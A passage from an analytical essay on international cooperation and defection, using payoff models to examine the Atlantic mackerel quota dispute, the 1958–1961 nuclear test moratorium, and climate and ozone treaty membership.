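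| Year | ICES advice (thousand tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Excess of quotas over advice | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 906 | 1,229 | 36% | 1,216 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 81% | 1,024 |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 12% | 838 |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 18% | 1,032 |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 41% | 1,083 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 49% | 1,047 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 52% | 1,057 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 34% | 898 |
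| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 32% | 755 (forecast) |

(For 2015 the advice was a range, and the table gives its upper end.)

The excess jumped when the arrangement lapsed, but it had been large before. Catches exceeded the advice by an average of 37% over 2014–2020 and 29% over 2021–2024. One reason for the earlier excess is that the signatories started with a total well above the advice. They agreed on 1.24 million tonnes for 2014, according to the Government of the Faroe Islands' *Mackerel agreement should herald new era of fisheries cooperation*, when ICES was advising about 890,000. ICES raised its advice in May 2014 to at most 1,011,000 tonnes. A larger total makes shares easier to settle because each party can accept a smaller percentage without catching less.

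The other reason is fishing by states outside the agreement. In 2015 the three signatories kept to their agreement, catching about 888,000 of the roughly 890,000 tonnes they had allotted themselves. Iceland, Greenland and Russia caught 328,000 tonnes, twice the reserve, which accounted for the whole excess over the TAC.

### How a catch becomes a claim

States that expect to negotiate shares have a reason to fish heavily first. The Faroes took about 2% of the total catch in 2009 and secured 12.6% in 2014, after four years of setting their own quotas. Norway's catch rose from 212,000 tonnes in 2020 to 294,000 in 2022, and its agreed share later rose from 22.5% to 28.24%. The EU fishing industry's main complaint in Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* is that the 2025 arrangement rewards countries for inflating their quotas.

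It is hard to tell how much of these gains came from the fishing itself, because mackerel had moved into Faroese and Icelandic waters, which would have strengthened both claims anyway. But governments seem to treat catches as evidence. Fiskeridirektoratet says it manages quotas for small coastal boats partly to document the presence of mackerel in Norwegian waters. The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* reports that, in talks on a related herring stock, the parties recorded that setting unilateral quotas did not imply that anyone accepted them. They probably included that statement because they expected someone to cite the quotas later.

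Past catches are a poor basis for agreement because the fish move, so each state's share depends on which years are counted. Iceland took almost none of the catch from 1998 to 2005 but 15% of it from 2008 to 2015. The main alternative is zonal attachment, which gives each state a share according to how much of the stock lives in its waters and for how long. That share also changes as the fish move, and the parties' preferred standard has changed with their interests. According to a record published by the Norwegian Government, the EU and Norway complained in January 2013 that Iceland and the Faroes had proposed nothing that respected zonal attachment. By 2025 the EU's fishing industry was basing its claim on past catches.

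A small example shows what happens when catches count towards shares. Suppose two identical states can safely take 100,000 tonnes a year between them. They expect to agree on shares after one more season, and the agreement will then run for ten years. This season each takes either 50,000 tonnes or 70,000. Each state that takes 70,000 lowers the safe total by 5,000 tonnes in every later year. Their catches over the eleven years, in thousands of tonnes, depend on how they will set the shares:

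| | Half each, whatever happens | In proportion to this season's catch |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (C) | 550 | 550 |
| A state overfishes alone (T) | 545 | 624 |
| A state restrains alone (S) | 525 | 446 |
| Both overfish (R) | 520 | 520 |

With fixed shares, each state does better by limiting its catch, whatever the other does, because overfishing loses it more fish later than it gains now. When shares follow catches, a state that overfishes alone takes 70 of the 120 caught, so it gets 58.3% of the later total of 95 a year. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the negotiators gave catches a weight of only 7% in setting shares and split the rest equally, each state would still gain by overfishing.

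A longer agreement would increase the incentive to overfish. Over twenty years, a state that overfished alone would gain 128,000 tonnes instead of 74,000. If shares were fixed, a longer agreement would strengthen the case for restraint.

The usual remedies for cheating do little here. Governments publish their quotas, so the others detect an excessive one at once, but if they respond by fishing more, they deplete their own stock too. Delay also hurts the parties less than in the war of attrition over cruisers, because each fleet earns money and builds up its claim while the talks continue. The price of mackerel for human consumption in Norway rose from 12.89 kroner a kilo in 2022 to 36.54 in 2025, which makes every extra tonne more tempting as the stock declines.

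### The cut advised for 2026

In September 2025 ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70% below its advice for 2025. It estimated the spawning stock, the weight of fish old enough to breed, at 2.74 million tonnes. That was below 3.07 million, the lowest level that had produced plenty of young fish in the past. Overfishing was only part of the cause, since few young fish had been joining the stock and ICES had revised its methods. Fiskeridirektoratet points out that ICES had underestimated the stock between 2010 and 2020, so the excess catches of those years probably did less harm than it seemed at the time.

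On 15 December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes signed the first mackerel arrangement to include Iceland. The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations between the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway* (2025) sets out its terms. The four set a total allowable catch of 299,010 tonnes, 71% above the main ICES advice. The arrangement runs through 2028 and continues after that unless a party gives twelve months' notice. The EU and Greenland were not parties, and the European Commission objected that the four had signed without consulting it (EU Reporter, *Commission concerned about mackerel arrangement between the UK, Norway, Iceland*).

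ICES had calculated the higher total as an alternative to its main advice. It carried a 57% chance that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027, compared with 50% under the main advice and 39% with no fishing. The larger problem was that the four parties had claimed 79.45% of the total for themselves, and the remaining states wanted more than was left. The four parties estimated, as reported in World Fishing, that the coastal states would catch about 107.5% of the TAC, compared with almost 118% without the deal. Adding Russia's quota of 67,548 tonnes brings the expected catch to about 389,000 tonnes, more than twice the main advice.

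In December the EU's members adopted the 70% cut on their own, with a provisional limit for the first half of 2026. EU-chaired talks on shares on 5 and 6 March ended without progress, and on 30 March the EU replaced its 70% cut with one of 48%, which matched the other parties' total. Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* attributes this to the lack of any agreement with other countries on a deeper cut. If the EU had stayed at 70%, it would have given up around 27,000 tonnes but reduced the expected total by only about 7%. An Irish industry leader told RTÉ that the change restored "the level playing field" with competitors.

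| Fishing year | ICES advice (tonnes) | TAC | Expected catch | Spawning stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 576,958 | 576,958 | 755,143 | 2.74 million tonnes, below the limit |
| 2026 | 174,357 | 299,010, set by four parties | About 389,000 | About 2.7 million tonnes forecast, below the limit |
| 2027 | 352,938 | 352,938, set by all six | – | Above the critical threshold again |

The advised catch for 2027 doubled because the stock had recovered above its critical threshold, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*. Lower catches may have helped, but so may a better supply of young fish. ICES had warned that its forecast depended heavily on assumptions about two- and three-year-old fish. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11% cut. If that cut is measured against the actual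 catch in 2026, the fleets took about 397,000 tonnes that year, close to the estimate above.

In London in October 2026, all six coastal parties adopted the new ICES figure but again failed to agree on shares, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. They had done the same in October 2024.

### Trade measures and the loss of certification

In 2013 the EU banned imports of Faroese herring and mackerel. It formally cited overfishing of herring, though The Grocer's *Mackerel on ice* links the sanctions to the mackerel dispute. The Faroes signed the mackerel arrangement within a year. The sanctions may have hurried them, but the share they received was six times their share of the 2009 catch, so the EU probably conceded more than they did.

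Buyers have also applied pressure. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, suspended its label for the region's mackerel in 2019. By 2021, declared quotas were 39% higher, and prices had also risen. The suspension failed to restrain governments partly because regaining the label depends on the health of the whole stock, so a country that cuts its quota alone gives up fish and still has no label. *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026) reports that supermarkets were still pressing the industry in October 2026, when they warned that it needed a long-term solution.

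In June 2026 every other member of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which manages fishing in international waters, voted to limit Russia's mackerel catch there to 1,495 tonnes. Members may not refuel Russian boats that exceed the limit or transfer fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the limit, according to PerishableNews' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* reports that the EU turned ships away over the summer. Nobody has yet shown that Russia is catching less.

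Not all members want to isolate Russia completely. In December 2026 the Faroes granted Russia 4,959 tonnes of mackerel for 2027, along with other fish, in return for cod and haddock in Russian waters, according to Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027*.

### How alike the parties are

The parties fall into two groups by size of catch. In 2024 Norway landed 250,000 tonnes, the UK 226,000 and the EU 158,000. Iceland, Russia and the Faroes each landed between 72,000 and 90,000, and Greenland 15,000. The parties' stakes differ more than their catches. Fishing dominates the Faroese economy but is a tiny part of the EU's. The EU is also the main export market for the other coastal states. The EU and UK have long catch records, whereas Iceland bases its claim on the recent arrival of the fish.

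These differences between the parties explain the stalemate better than any similarity. Identical states could divide the catch equally, and none would have grounds to ask for more. In the mackerel fishery, each standard of fairness favours some parties over others, and they disagree over which standard to use as well as how large each share should be.

Other differences have made agreement easier. Norwegian crews value access to British waters, so in 2025 Norway transferred 18,463 tonnes of quota to the UK under a deal that also let Norwegian boats catch 96,237 tonnes there. The December arrangement relies on similar transfers, which raise the UK's share from 25.36% to 30.55%. But these bargains depend on where the fish go. Norwegian boats used nearly all their access to British waters in 2023 and 2024, but by late October 2025 they had used less than half, because mackerel were plentiful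 closer to home.

The parties are most alike in that each can set its own quota and none can stop the others from doing so. This causes the overfishing, which would continue even among identical states as long as they expected current catches to count towards their future shares.

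## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between early November 1958 and the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons. No treaty required this. Each government had announced a pause while the three negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva, and each could end its pause with another announcement. The Soviet Union did so on 30 August 1961, and two days later it began the most powerful series of tests that any country had yet held. Japan had given two years' notice before leaving the naval treaties. The Soviet return to testing looks much more like early-mover defection than Japan's exit does.

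### How the pause began

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government said that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start one, so for some months it would lose little by stopping. President Dwight Eisenhower replied angrily and went ahead with the American series, which he enlarged in case he decided to stop testing afterwards.

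McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, uses government records to follow the argument over a test halt inside Eisenhower's administration. Officials on both sides believed the United States was ahead in warhead design. James Killian, the president's science adviser, concluded that a halt would preserve the lead. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, conceded that the gap would probably narrow if both countries went on testing, but he still thought a halt would hurt the United States because it would have to abandon some of its weapons research. The State Department worried more about how the country looked abroad while it refused to stop testing.

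In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend US tests for a year from 31 October, the day the Geneva talks would open. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then hurried to test while they could, because the data would keep its value once testing stopped. Past tests, unlike past mackerel catches, did not count towards any country's share. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, and two more on 1 and 3 November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) objected that the Soviet Union was still testing after the talks had begun, but he kept to the US pause.

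| Year | American tests | Soviet tests | French tests | Soviet atmospheric yield at Novaya Zemlya (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 0 | 16.2 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 | 86.2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 1 | 132.7 |

The test counts are the usual published totals. The yields come from *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) and cover only those Arctic islands, where the Soviet Union exploded its largest weapons. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

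### Free to resume

In August 1959 the United States extended its pause in testing to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union promised not to test as long as the Americans and British did not. Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about what to do when the extension ran out. *Memorandum of Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that Christian Herter, the secretary of state, wanted to continue the pause week by week while saying publicly that the United States had no present intention of testing but reserved the right to do so.

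Eisenhower (1959) similarly said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* on 29 December that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would not do so without announcing it first. The United States then carried out no tests except some laboratory-scale experiments, with nuclear yields equivalent to less than a pound of TNT.

This made the pause open-ended. The advantage was that neither side had a last round to prepare for, as both would have had with a fixed expiry date. But the United States had now said publicly that it might announce new tests on any day, and Eisenhower had not said how much notice he would give.

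On 13 February 1960 France exploded its first atomic bomb, of about 70 kilotons, in the Algerian Sahara. France had no part in the Geneva talks and had not promised to stop testing. It tested three more bombs in the atmosphere by the end of April 1961, and so gained on the three older nuclear powers while they were not testing. France was also an ally of the United States and Britain, which let Soviet officials complain that one side of the Cold War was still testing. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept to the moratorium for eighteen months after the first French explosion.

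### The Soviet series and the American answer

On 21 June 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, told a rally in Moscow that his country would test again as soon as the United States did. On 10 July he summoned his nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would resume that autumn. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that further tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to others. The Soviet government announced the decision publicly on 30 August, accusing the Americans of being about to resume testing. *Time* reported that the first explosion came 49 hours later.

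By the American count, the Soviet Union then set off 45 bombs in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The table's total for 1961 is higher, so American monitors probably missed some small explosions or failed to separate them. Time's *The Atom* reported that the tests came so fast that air samples often held debris from more than one. The largest, on 30 October, had an official yield of 50 megatons, though Khalturin and colleagues think 58 more likely. The combined yield of the autumn's tests at Novaya Zemlya was about two-thirds of the 125 megatons that Time gave for all known American and British tests since 1946.

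Soviet preparations had started well before Khrushchev's July meeting. A week after the first explosion, American intelligence agencies judged in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) that Moscow had decided in late July to resume testing but had been preparing its test sites for many months. Wellerstein's account of the meeting dates the decision at least two weeks earlier. Khalturin and colleagues report that during the moratorium the Soviet Union built a range on Novaya Zemlya for explosions of around 100 megatons. *Time* had reported in 1958 that the United States needed 18 months to prepare a full-scale test. If the Soviet Union needed as long, it began preparing in about March 1960.

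These preparations do not prove that Moscow always meant to break the moratorium, since a government that expected its rival to resume testing would also have prepared. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, notes that the Soviet Union began digging test tunnels on the islands in 1960. Tunnels would have been most useful under a treaty that banned atmospheric tests but allowed underground ones, so Moscow seems to have been preparing for several outcomes.

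President John F. Kennedy ordered new underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada on 15 September. McDonnell notes, citing a history of American testing, that this first series had little scientific value because the laboratories had prepared it in a hurry. The United States had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific after 1958. It did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, partly because Kennedy chose to wait. Britain agreed to join the new tests, but Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds that London was very reluctant and that neither the military nor the scientists lobbied strongly for testing.

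Moscow announced its own defection, so there was almost no detection lag. The Soviet head start came from the months the Americans needed to mount a comparable series of tests.

### Fear of holding back alone

In May 1961 Robert Komer, who worked on Kennedy's National Security Council staff, argued for resuming tests even though he thought the United States had fairly little to gain from them. His reason was that the Soviet Union might test in secret while the Americans held back, and slowly pull ahead.

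This is the reasoning of a player in a stag hunt. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold to the pause and 1.5 if both resume. A state that resumes alone gets 2.5, because it gains a lead but loses the benefits of restraint, and a state that holds alone gets 1. By the stag-hunt formula given earlier, holding is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold is at least 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. A government should therefore hold if it puts the chance of its rival resuming at 40%, and resume if it puts that chance at 60%.

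A state that keeps its test sites, instruments and crews ready can respond in weeks instead of months if its rival resumes testing, so it loses less by holding alone. If this raises the payoff from holding alone to 1.4 and the other payoffs stay the same, the state can wait even if it sees only a 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 17%, chance that its rival will hold. At 1.5, the state would lose nothing by waiting, however much it distrusted its rival.

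Readiness can also help a state to break the pause, since crews who can answer a rival's tests quickly can also go first.

| Situation | Payoff from resuming alone (T) | Payoff from holding alone (S) | Highest chance of the rival resuming at which holding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| State not ready | 2.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| State ready to answer | 2.5 | 1.4 | 83% |
| Both ready, so any lead is short | 2.1 | 1.4 | 90% |
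| State ready, with a large series of its own prepared | 2.9 | 1.4 | 50% |

In the last row, the prepared series raises the payoff from going first by as much as readiness raises the payoff from waiting, so the two effects cancel out. If the series were worth a little more, pushing T above 3, the state would prefer to break the pause even if it were certain its rival would keep to it. Readiness does the most to stabilize a moratorium when both sides have it, because neither can then expect much of a lead. In 1961, only the Soviet Union was ready for a large series of atmospheric tests.

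The two sides' fears could not be equal either. An American delegate later told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which took over the talks in 1962, that Moscow could see that the open societies of the West had stopped testing, while the West could not see into the Soviet Union. In April 1961 American intelligence thought the Soviets had probably not cheated, because exposure would have done them too much political damage. Officials like Komer still worried about the next few years. In July Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended starting preparations to resume testing, arguing that one-sided Soviet testing could gravely endanger the country. Preparing would have reduced the disadvantage of testing second, but if Moscow had noticed, it would also have supported the Soviet claim that the Americans were about to test.

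### Pre-emption games

In a pre-emption game, unlike a stag hunt, a state has a reason to move even when it is sure of its rival's restraint, because going first brings a gain of its own. It only has to decide when. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole set out the standard model in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Two identical firms must each decide when to adopt an invention. Adopting gets cheaper with time, but whichever firm adopts the invention first earns more until the other adopts it too.

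The same reasoning applies to test series that improve with preparation. Suppose the first state to break a pause gets 1 if it does so at once, rising steadily to 3 if it waits until month 24. The state that follows gets 2 whenever the break comes. A state with no rival would wait until month 24. But if a state has a rival that expects it to wait that long, the rival will break in month 23 and get 2.92 instead of 2. The first state can foresee that and break in month 22. The undercutting continues back to month 12, when going first is worth 2, the same as going second.

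The break thus comes a year early. The race to be first uses up the whole advantage of being first, leaving the leader no better off than the follower, which is the "rent equalization" of the title. Readiness to respond also helps here, but less. If it raises the follower's payoff from 2 to 2.5, it delays the break from month 12 to month 18 but does not prevent it. Fudenberg and Tirole also find that when the gain from going first is small enough, the two firms can wait and adopt together later, which benefits both. In the example, a pause worth more than 3 to each side could last, because breaking it would yield less at any date.

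The two models call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, better information about a rival's intentions can preserve cooperation. In a pre-emption game, a state that learns its rival plans to move in month 24 has a reason to move in month 23, so the parties have to reduce the head start gained by moving first.

### Why the Soviet Union resumed

The Soviet Union had a military motive to test regardless of what the Americans did next. The CIA estimate lists several technical reasons for testing, including work on lighter warheads, and suggests that missile defence was probably the most urgent. The Soviet Union had hardly any long-range missiles in service, and Wellerstein describes the American advantage in nuclear weapons as many-fold. A halt in testing preserved some of that advantage, which is why McDonnell finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed the moratorium at all.

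The tests did bring some progress. The Office of the Historian's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group*, an American evaluation from January 1962, found much more Soviet interest in boosting, which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. It also concluded that the Soviet Union would need more tests to match the lightest American weapons.

The Berlin crisis explains when the Soviet Union resumed testing better than military need does. Since 1958 Khrushchev had been threatening to end Western access to West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany. According to the CIA estimate, he tried several shows of strength in the summer of 1961, including a larger defence budget, and resumed testing after they failed to change the West's position. *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, a brief news summary, reports that on 9 September he blamed the tests on Western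 threats of war over Germany. But work on the test sites had begun many months before that summer, so Berlin cannot be the whole explanation.

Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that his scientists and generals had pressed him to resume testing. The generals may well have done so, but he announced the tests himself at the July meeting, and a leading scientist objected. American presidents faced similar pressure for longer without giving in. By late 1959, Time reported, Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York was calling for new tests. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built American warheads, did the same two days after Kennedy's election.

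The French tests look more like a pretext. Moscow complained about them, and they made the moratorium less valuable to it, because France, an ally of its rivals, was the only country still testing. But the CIA estimate does not list them among the Soviet motives, and nothing about them had changed in the summer of 1961.

The Soviet Union, then, probably began preparing to test out of military need and probably chose the date because of Berlin. The CIA analysts were writing within days of the event and had to infer Soviet thinking from Soviet behaviour, but their account is hard to reconcile with either model above. They thought that early in 1961 Soviet leaders expected the Americans to resume soon, which would have let Moscow test while Washington took the blame. By July or August it seemed that the Americans had not decided to resume, and the Soviet Union went ahead alone. In a stag hunt,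 less fear of American tests should have made Moscow more willing to wait. In a pre-emption game, Moscow should have been trying to test before the Americans, but it seems to have hoped they would go first.

Kennedy had the same hope. After meeting Khrushchev in Vienna in June, he told congressional leaders that the main question was how to end the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible. The summer of 1961 resembled the war of attrition over cruisers, with each side waiting for the other to take the blame. In such a contest, the side with more to lose by waiting moves first. That was the Soviet side, because Khrushchev had a crisis in Berlin and a weaker arsenal. The Soviet Union probably now preferred testing by both sides to testing by neither (R > C), as Japan had come to prefer an unrestricted naval race by 1934.

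### The stalemate over inspections

During the moratorium, negotiators in Geneva tried to replace it with a treaty. They agreed on much but could not settle how often foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Other countries can collect the radioactive debris from an explosion in the atmosphere, but an underground explosion shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does.

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In January 1959, after the Americans had analysed their own tests from October, Killian told Eisenhower that the threshold for underground tests was nearer 20 kilotons than five. Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, said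 the next month that the United States might have avoided the talks had it known this earlier. Burr and Montford add that the new finding turned out to be wrong.

The two sides still came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. They agreed to ban every test except small underground ones, and to cover those with a further moratorium. Only the length of that moratorium and the number of inspections remained to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

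In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 inspections a year, one for every five unexplained tremors they expected on Soviet territory. Gullion, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the U.S. Disarmament Administration*, records that in 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff opposed even 20 as an upper limit. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961 and renewed it about a year later. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the United States lowered its figure early in 1963 from between 10 and 12 to seven. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

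A rough calculation shows how much the difference mattered. According to a CIA article on the 1958 experts' conference, unexplained tremors might prompt as many as 100 demands for inspection a year. Suppose five of those 100 tremors are secret tests and inspectors choose at random which to visit.

| Inspections a year | Position | Chance of visiting at least one of five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
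| 3 | Soviet offer | 14% |
| 5 | Lowest figure Kennedy would consider | 23% |
| 7 | American proposal of early 1963 | 31% |
| 20 | Earlier American figure | 68% |

Real inspectors would do better than this because they would go to the most suspicious places. Even so, either three or seven visits would create some risk for a cheat without making detection certain. If catching cheats had been all that mattered, the two governments should have been able to agree on a number in between.

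Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev called the inspectors spies and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. Each visit would therefore have helped the United States at the Soviet Union's expense, even if nobody cheated. Kennedy also needed the Senate's approval, and conservative Republicans there wanted an inspection system without gaps. The negotiating parties had never agreed on what an inspection was. In March 1963 an American delegate at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk's complaint that nobody could yet answer the question "the number of what?"

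Khrushchev would not accept more than three on-site inspections a year, and Kennedy would not accept fewer than five. There may have been no number that both could accept, which would make this a deadlock in the strict sense. But McNamara argued that the United States would be at greater risk without a treaty than with one, and both leaders kept returning to the talks. That suggests a stalemate in which each thought the other might still compromise.

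### The treaty of 1963

A test ban that left out underground tests did not need inspectors. The United States had proposed such a ban in April 1959, but Khrushchev dismissed it as "deceptive to the world" and kept rejecting a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text by late July. On 5 August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

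Burr and Montford attribute the change mainly to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the better relations that followed. They report that Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. The two governments had also just finished their largest series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by banning further ones than they would have in 1959. In 1961, Sakharov had hoped that the Soviet Union could learn as much as possible from that autumn's tests and so make them its last in the atmosphere.

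None of the three signatories tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to join and tested there until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The table *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* lists 61 Soviet tests with a combined yield of 24.5 megatons in 1956–1960, and 87 with a combined yield of 6.7 megatons in 1966–1970. This fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom about shallow treaties.

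A party may leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification only on conditions that included continued underground testing, better monitoring of other countries, and readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly. For years afterwards, the United States maintained a base for such tests at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific.

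## Why states join or leave climate and ozone treaties

The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most nuclear testing in the atmosphere by restraining only three countries. A treaty to protect the climate or the ozone layer must restrain many more, because gases released anywhere spread around the world. Each state benefits from the others' emissions cuts even if it makes none, so it has a reason to stay out.

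States have behaved very differently towards three climate and ozone treaties. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy ozone. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrial countries. The United States abandoned it before it took effect, and Canada withdrew afterwards. The United States has also left the Paris Agreement of 2015 twice.

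### A treaty among 100 identical states

The standard model of treaty membership comes from the economists Michael Hoel (1992) and Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993), and from Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose the emission cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

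Suppose there are 100 identical states. Cutting emissions costs a state 2.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that cuts alone loses 1.5, and two that cut together lose 0.5 each. Three that cut together gain 0.5 each, while the other 97 gain 3 each without cutting. If all 100 cut, each would gain 97.5.

The coalition of three is stable. If a member leaves, the other two would lose by continuing to cut, so they stop, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth state would get 1.5 by joining but gets 3 by staying out.

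| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 50 | 49 |
| 100 | 97.5 | – | 99 |

In any coalition of more than three states, the remaining members keep cutting after one leaves. The state that leaves saves 2.5 and loses only the benefit of its own cut, which is 1, so it gains 1.5. The next state to leave would gain the same amount, and so on until only three are left. Those three produce a total gain of 292.5 across all 100 states, 3% of the 9,750 that full membership would bring.

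The stable number of members is the cost of cutting divided by the benefit to each state, rounded up. If cutting cost 49.5 instead of 2.5, fifty states would join and secure half of the possible gain, but full membership would be worth only 50.5 to each state. In this example, the treaty achieves the least when states could gain the most from full membership. Barrett concluded more generally that such agreements do little when many countries share a resource.

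The model does not determine which three states join. Each state would rather have an outsider's payoff of 3 than a member's payoff of 0.5, so each has a reason to wait for three others to join. Identical states that agree on what a treaty should require can therefore still reach a stalemate over who has to join it.

### Larger coalitions in later models

The coalition stays small mainly because the other members respond weakly when a state leaves. In the example, they do not respond at all unless fewer than three remain. In a more realistic version, each state chooses how much to cut emissions, and the cost rises with the square of the cut. Each member takes account of the benefit to all members, so each cuts more as the coalition grows and less if a member leaves.

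This stronger response still supports only three members. Suppose each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every state, and a state's cost is half the square of its cut. A state on its own cuts by 1 unit, while each member of a coalition of four cuts by 4. If one member leaves, the four states' total cuts fall from 16 units to 10. The state that left loses 6 in benefits but saves 7.5 in costs. A state leaving a coalition of three would lose 4 and save 4, so it may as well stay.

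In *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, Karp and Sakamoto (2018) point out that the stable number of members in this version does not depend on how harmful the pollution is. They therefore reject the general claim that cooperation is weakest where it is most valuable. If costs rise almost in a straight line, the same model can support nearly full membership.

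The standard model also gives states only one chance to join, so they cannot respond when another state leaves. Karp and Sakamoto let any state reopen the treaty in each round, which dissolves the old coalition and leads to a new one. In the 100-state example, a large coalition can then last if the discount factor is above 0.6. If a round lasts one year, this means states must discount the future at less than 67% a year, which almost any government could do. If states can respond to an exit only once a decade, the limit falls to about 5% a year, which is much harder to meet.

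Dissolving the treaty can punish a state for leaving, but the remaining members must be willing to do it. After one state leaves a treaty of 100, the other 99 still get 96.5 each. They will dissolve it only if they think new talks are likely to bring everyone back. But if the talks are certain to succeed, a state can leave, enjoy one round of free riding and rejoin. With a discount factor of 0.9, full membership lasts only if states think each new round of talks has between about a 90% and 98% chance of restoring it.

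Karp and Sakamoto call this kind of belief "sober optimism". In one of their examples, with 15 states and a discount factor of 0.7, a treaty of seven members requires a belief between 10.7% and 11.3%. The range widens when states are more patient, but governments seem unlikely to share expectations this precise. The model shows that large treaties are possible, much as the folk theorem does, but it does not give a strong reason to expect them.

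### Kyoto after the American refusal

The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut their emissions in 2008–2012 by an average of about 5%, mostly from 1990 levels, and set no limits for developing countries. In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States, which had signed the treaty, would not ratify it. Because the United States was never bound by the treaty's limits, this was free riding rather than withdrawal.

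Australia also refused to ratify in 2002 and reversed that decision only in 2007. But the EU, Japan, Canada and Russia all ratified. The American refusal improved the bargaining position of the remaining states, because the treaty could take effect only if the industrial countries that joined accounted for at least 55% of all industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36%, so without it the treaty needed Russia and at least one of Japan and Canada.

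Canada and Japan would ratify the treaty only if they received generous credit for "sinks", such as forests that absorb carbon (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). They were worried about leakage, the movement of polluting industries to countries without emissions limits. The credit kept both countries in the treaty by weakening their obligations.

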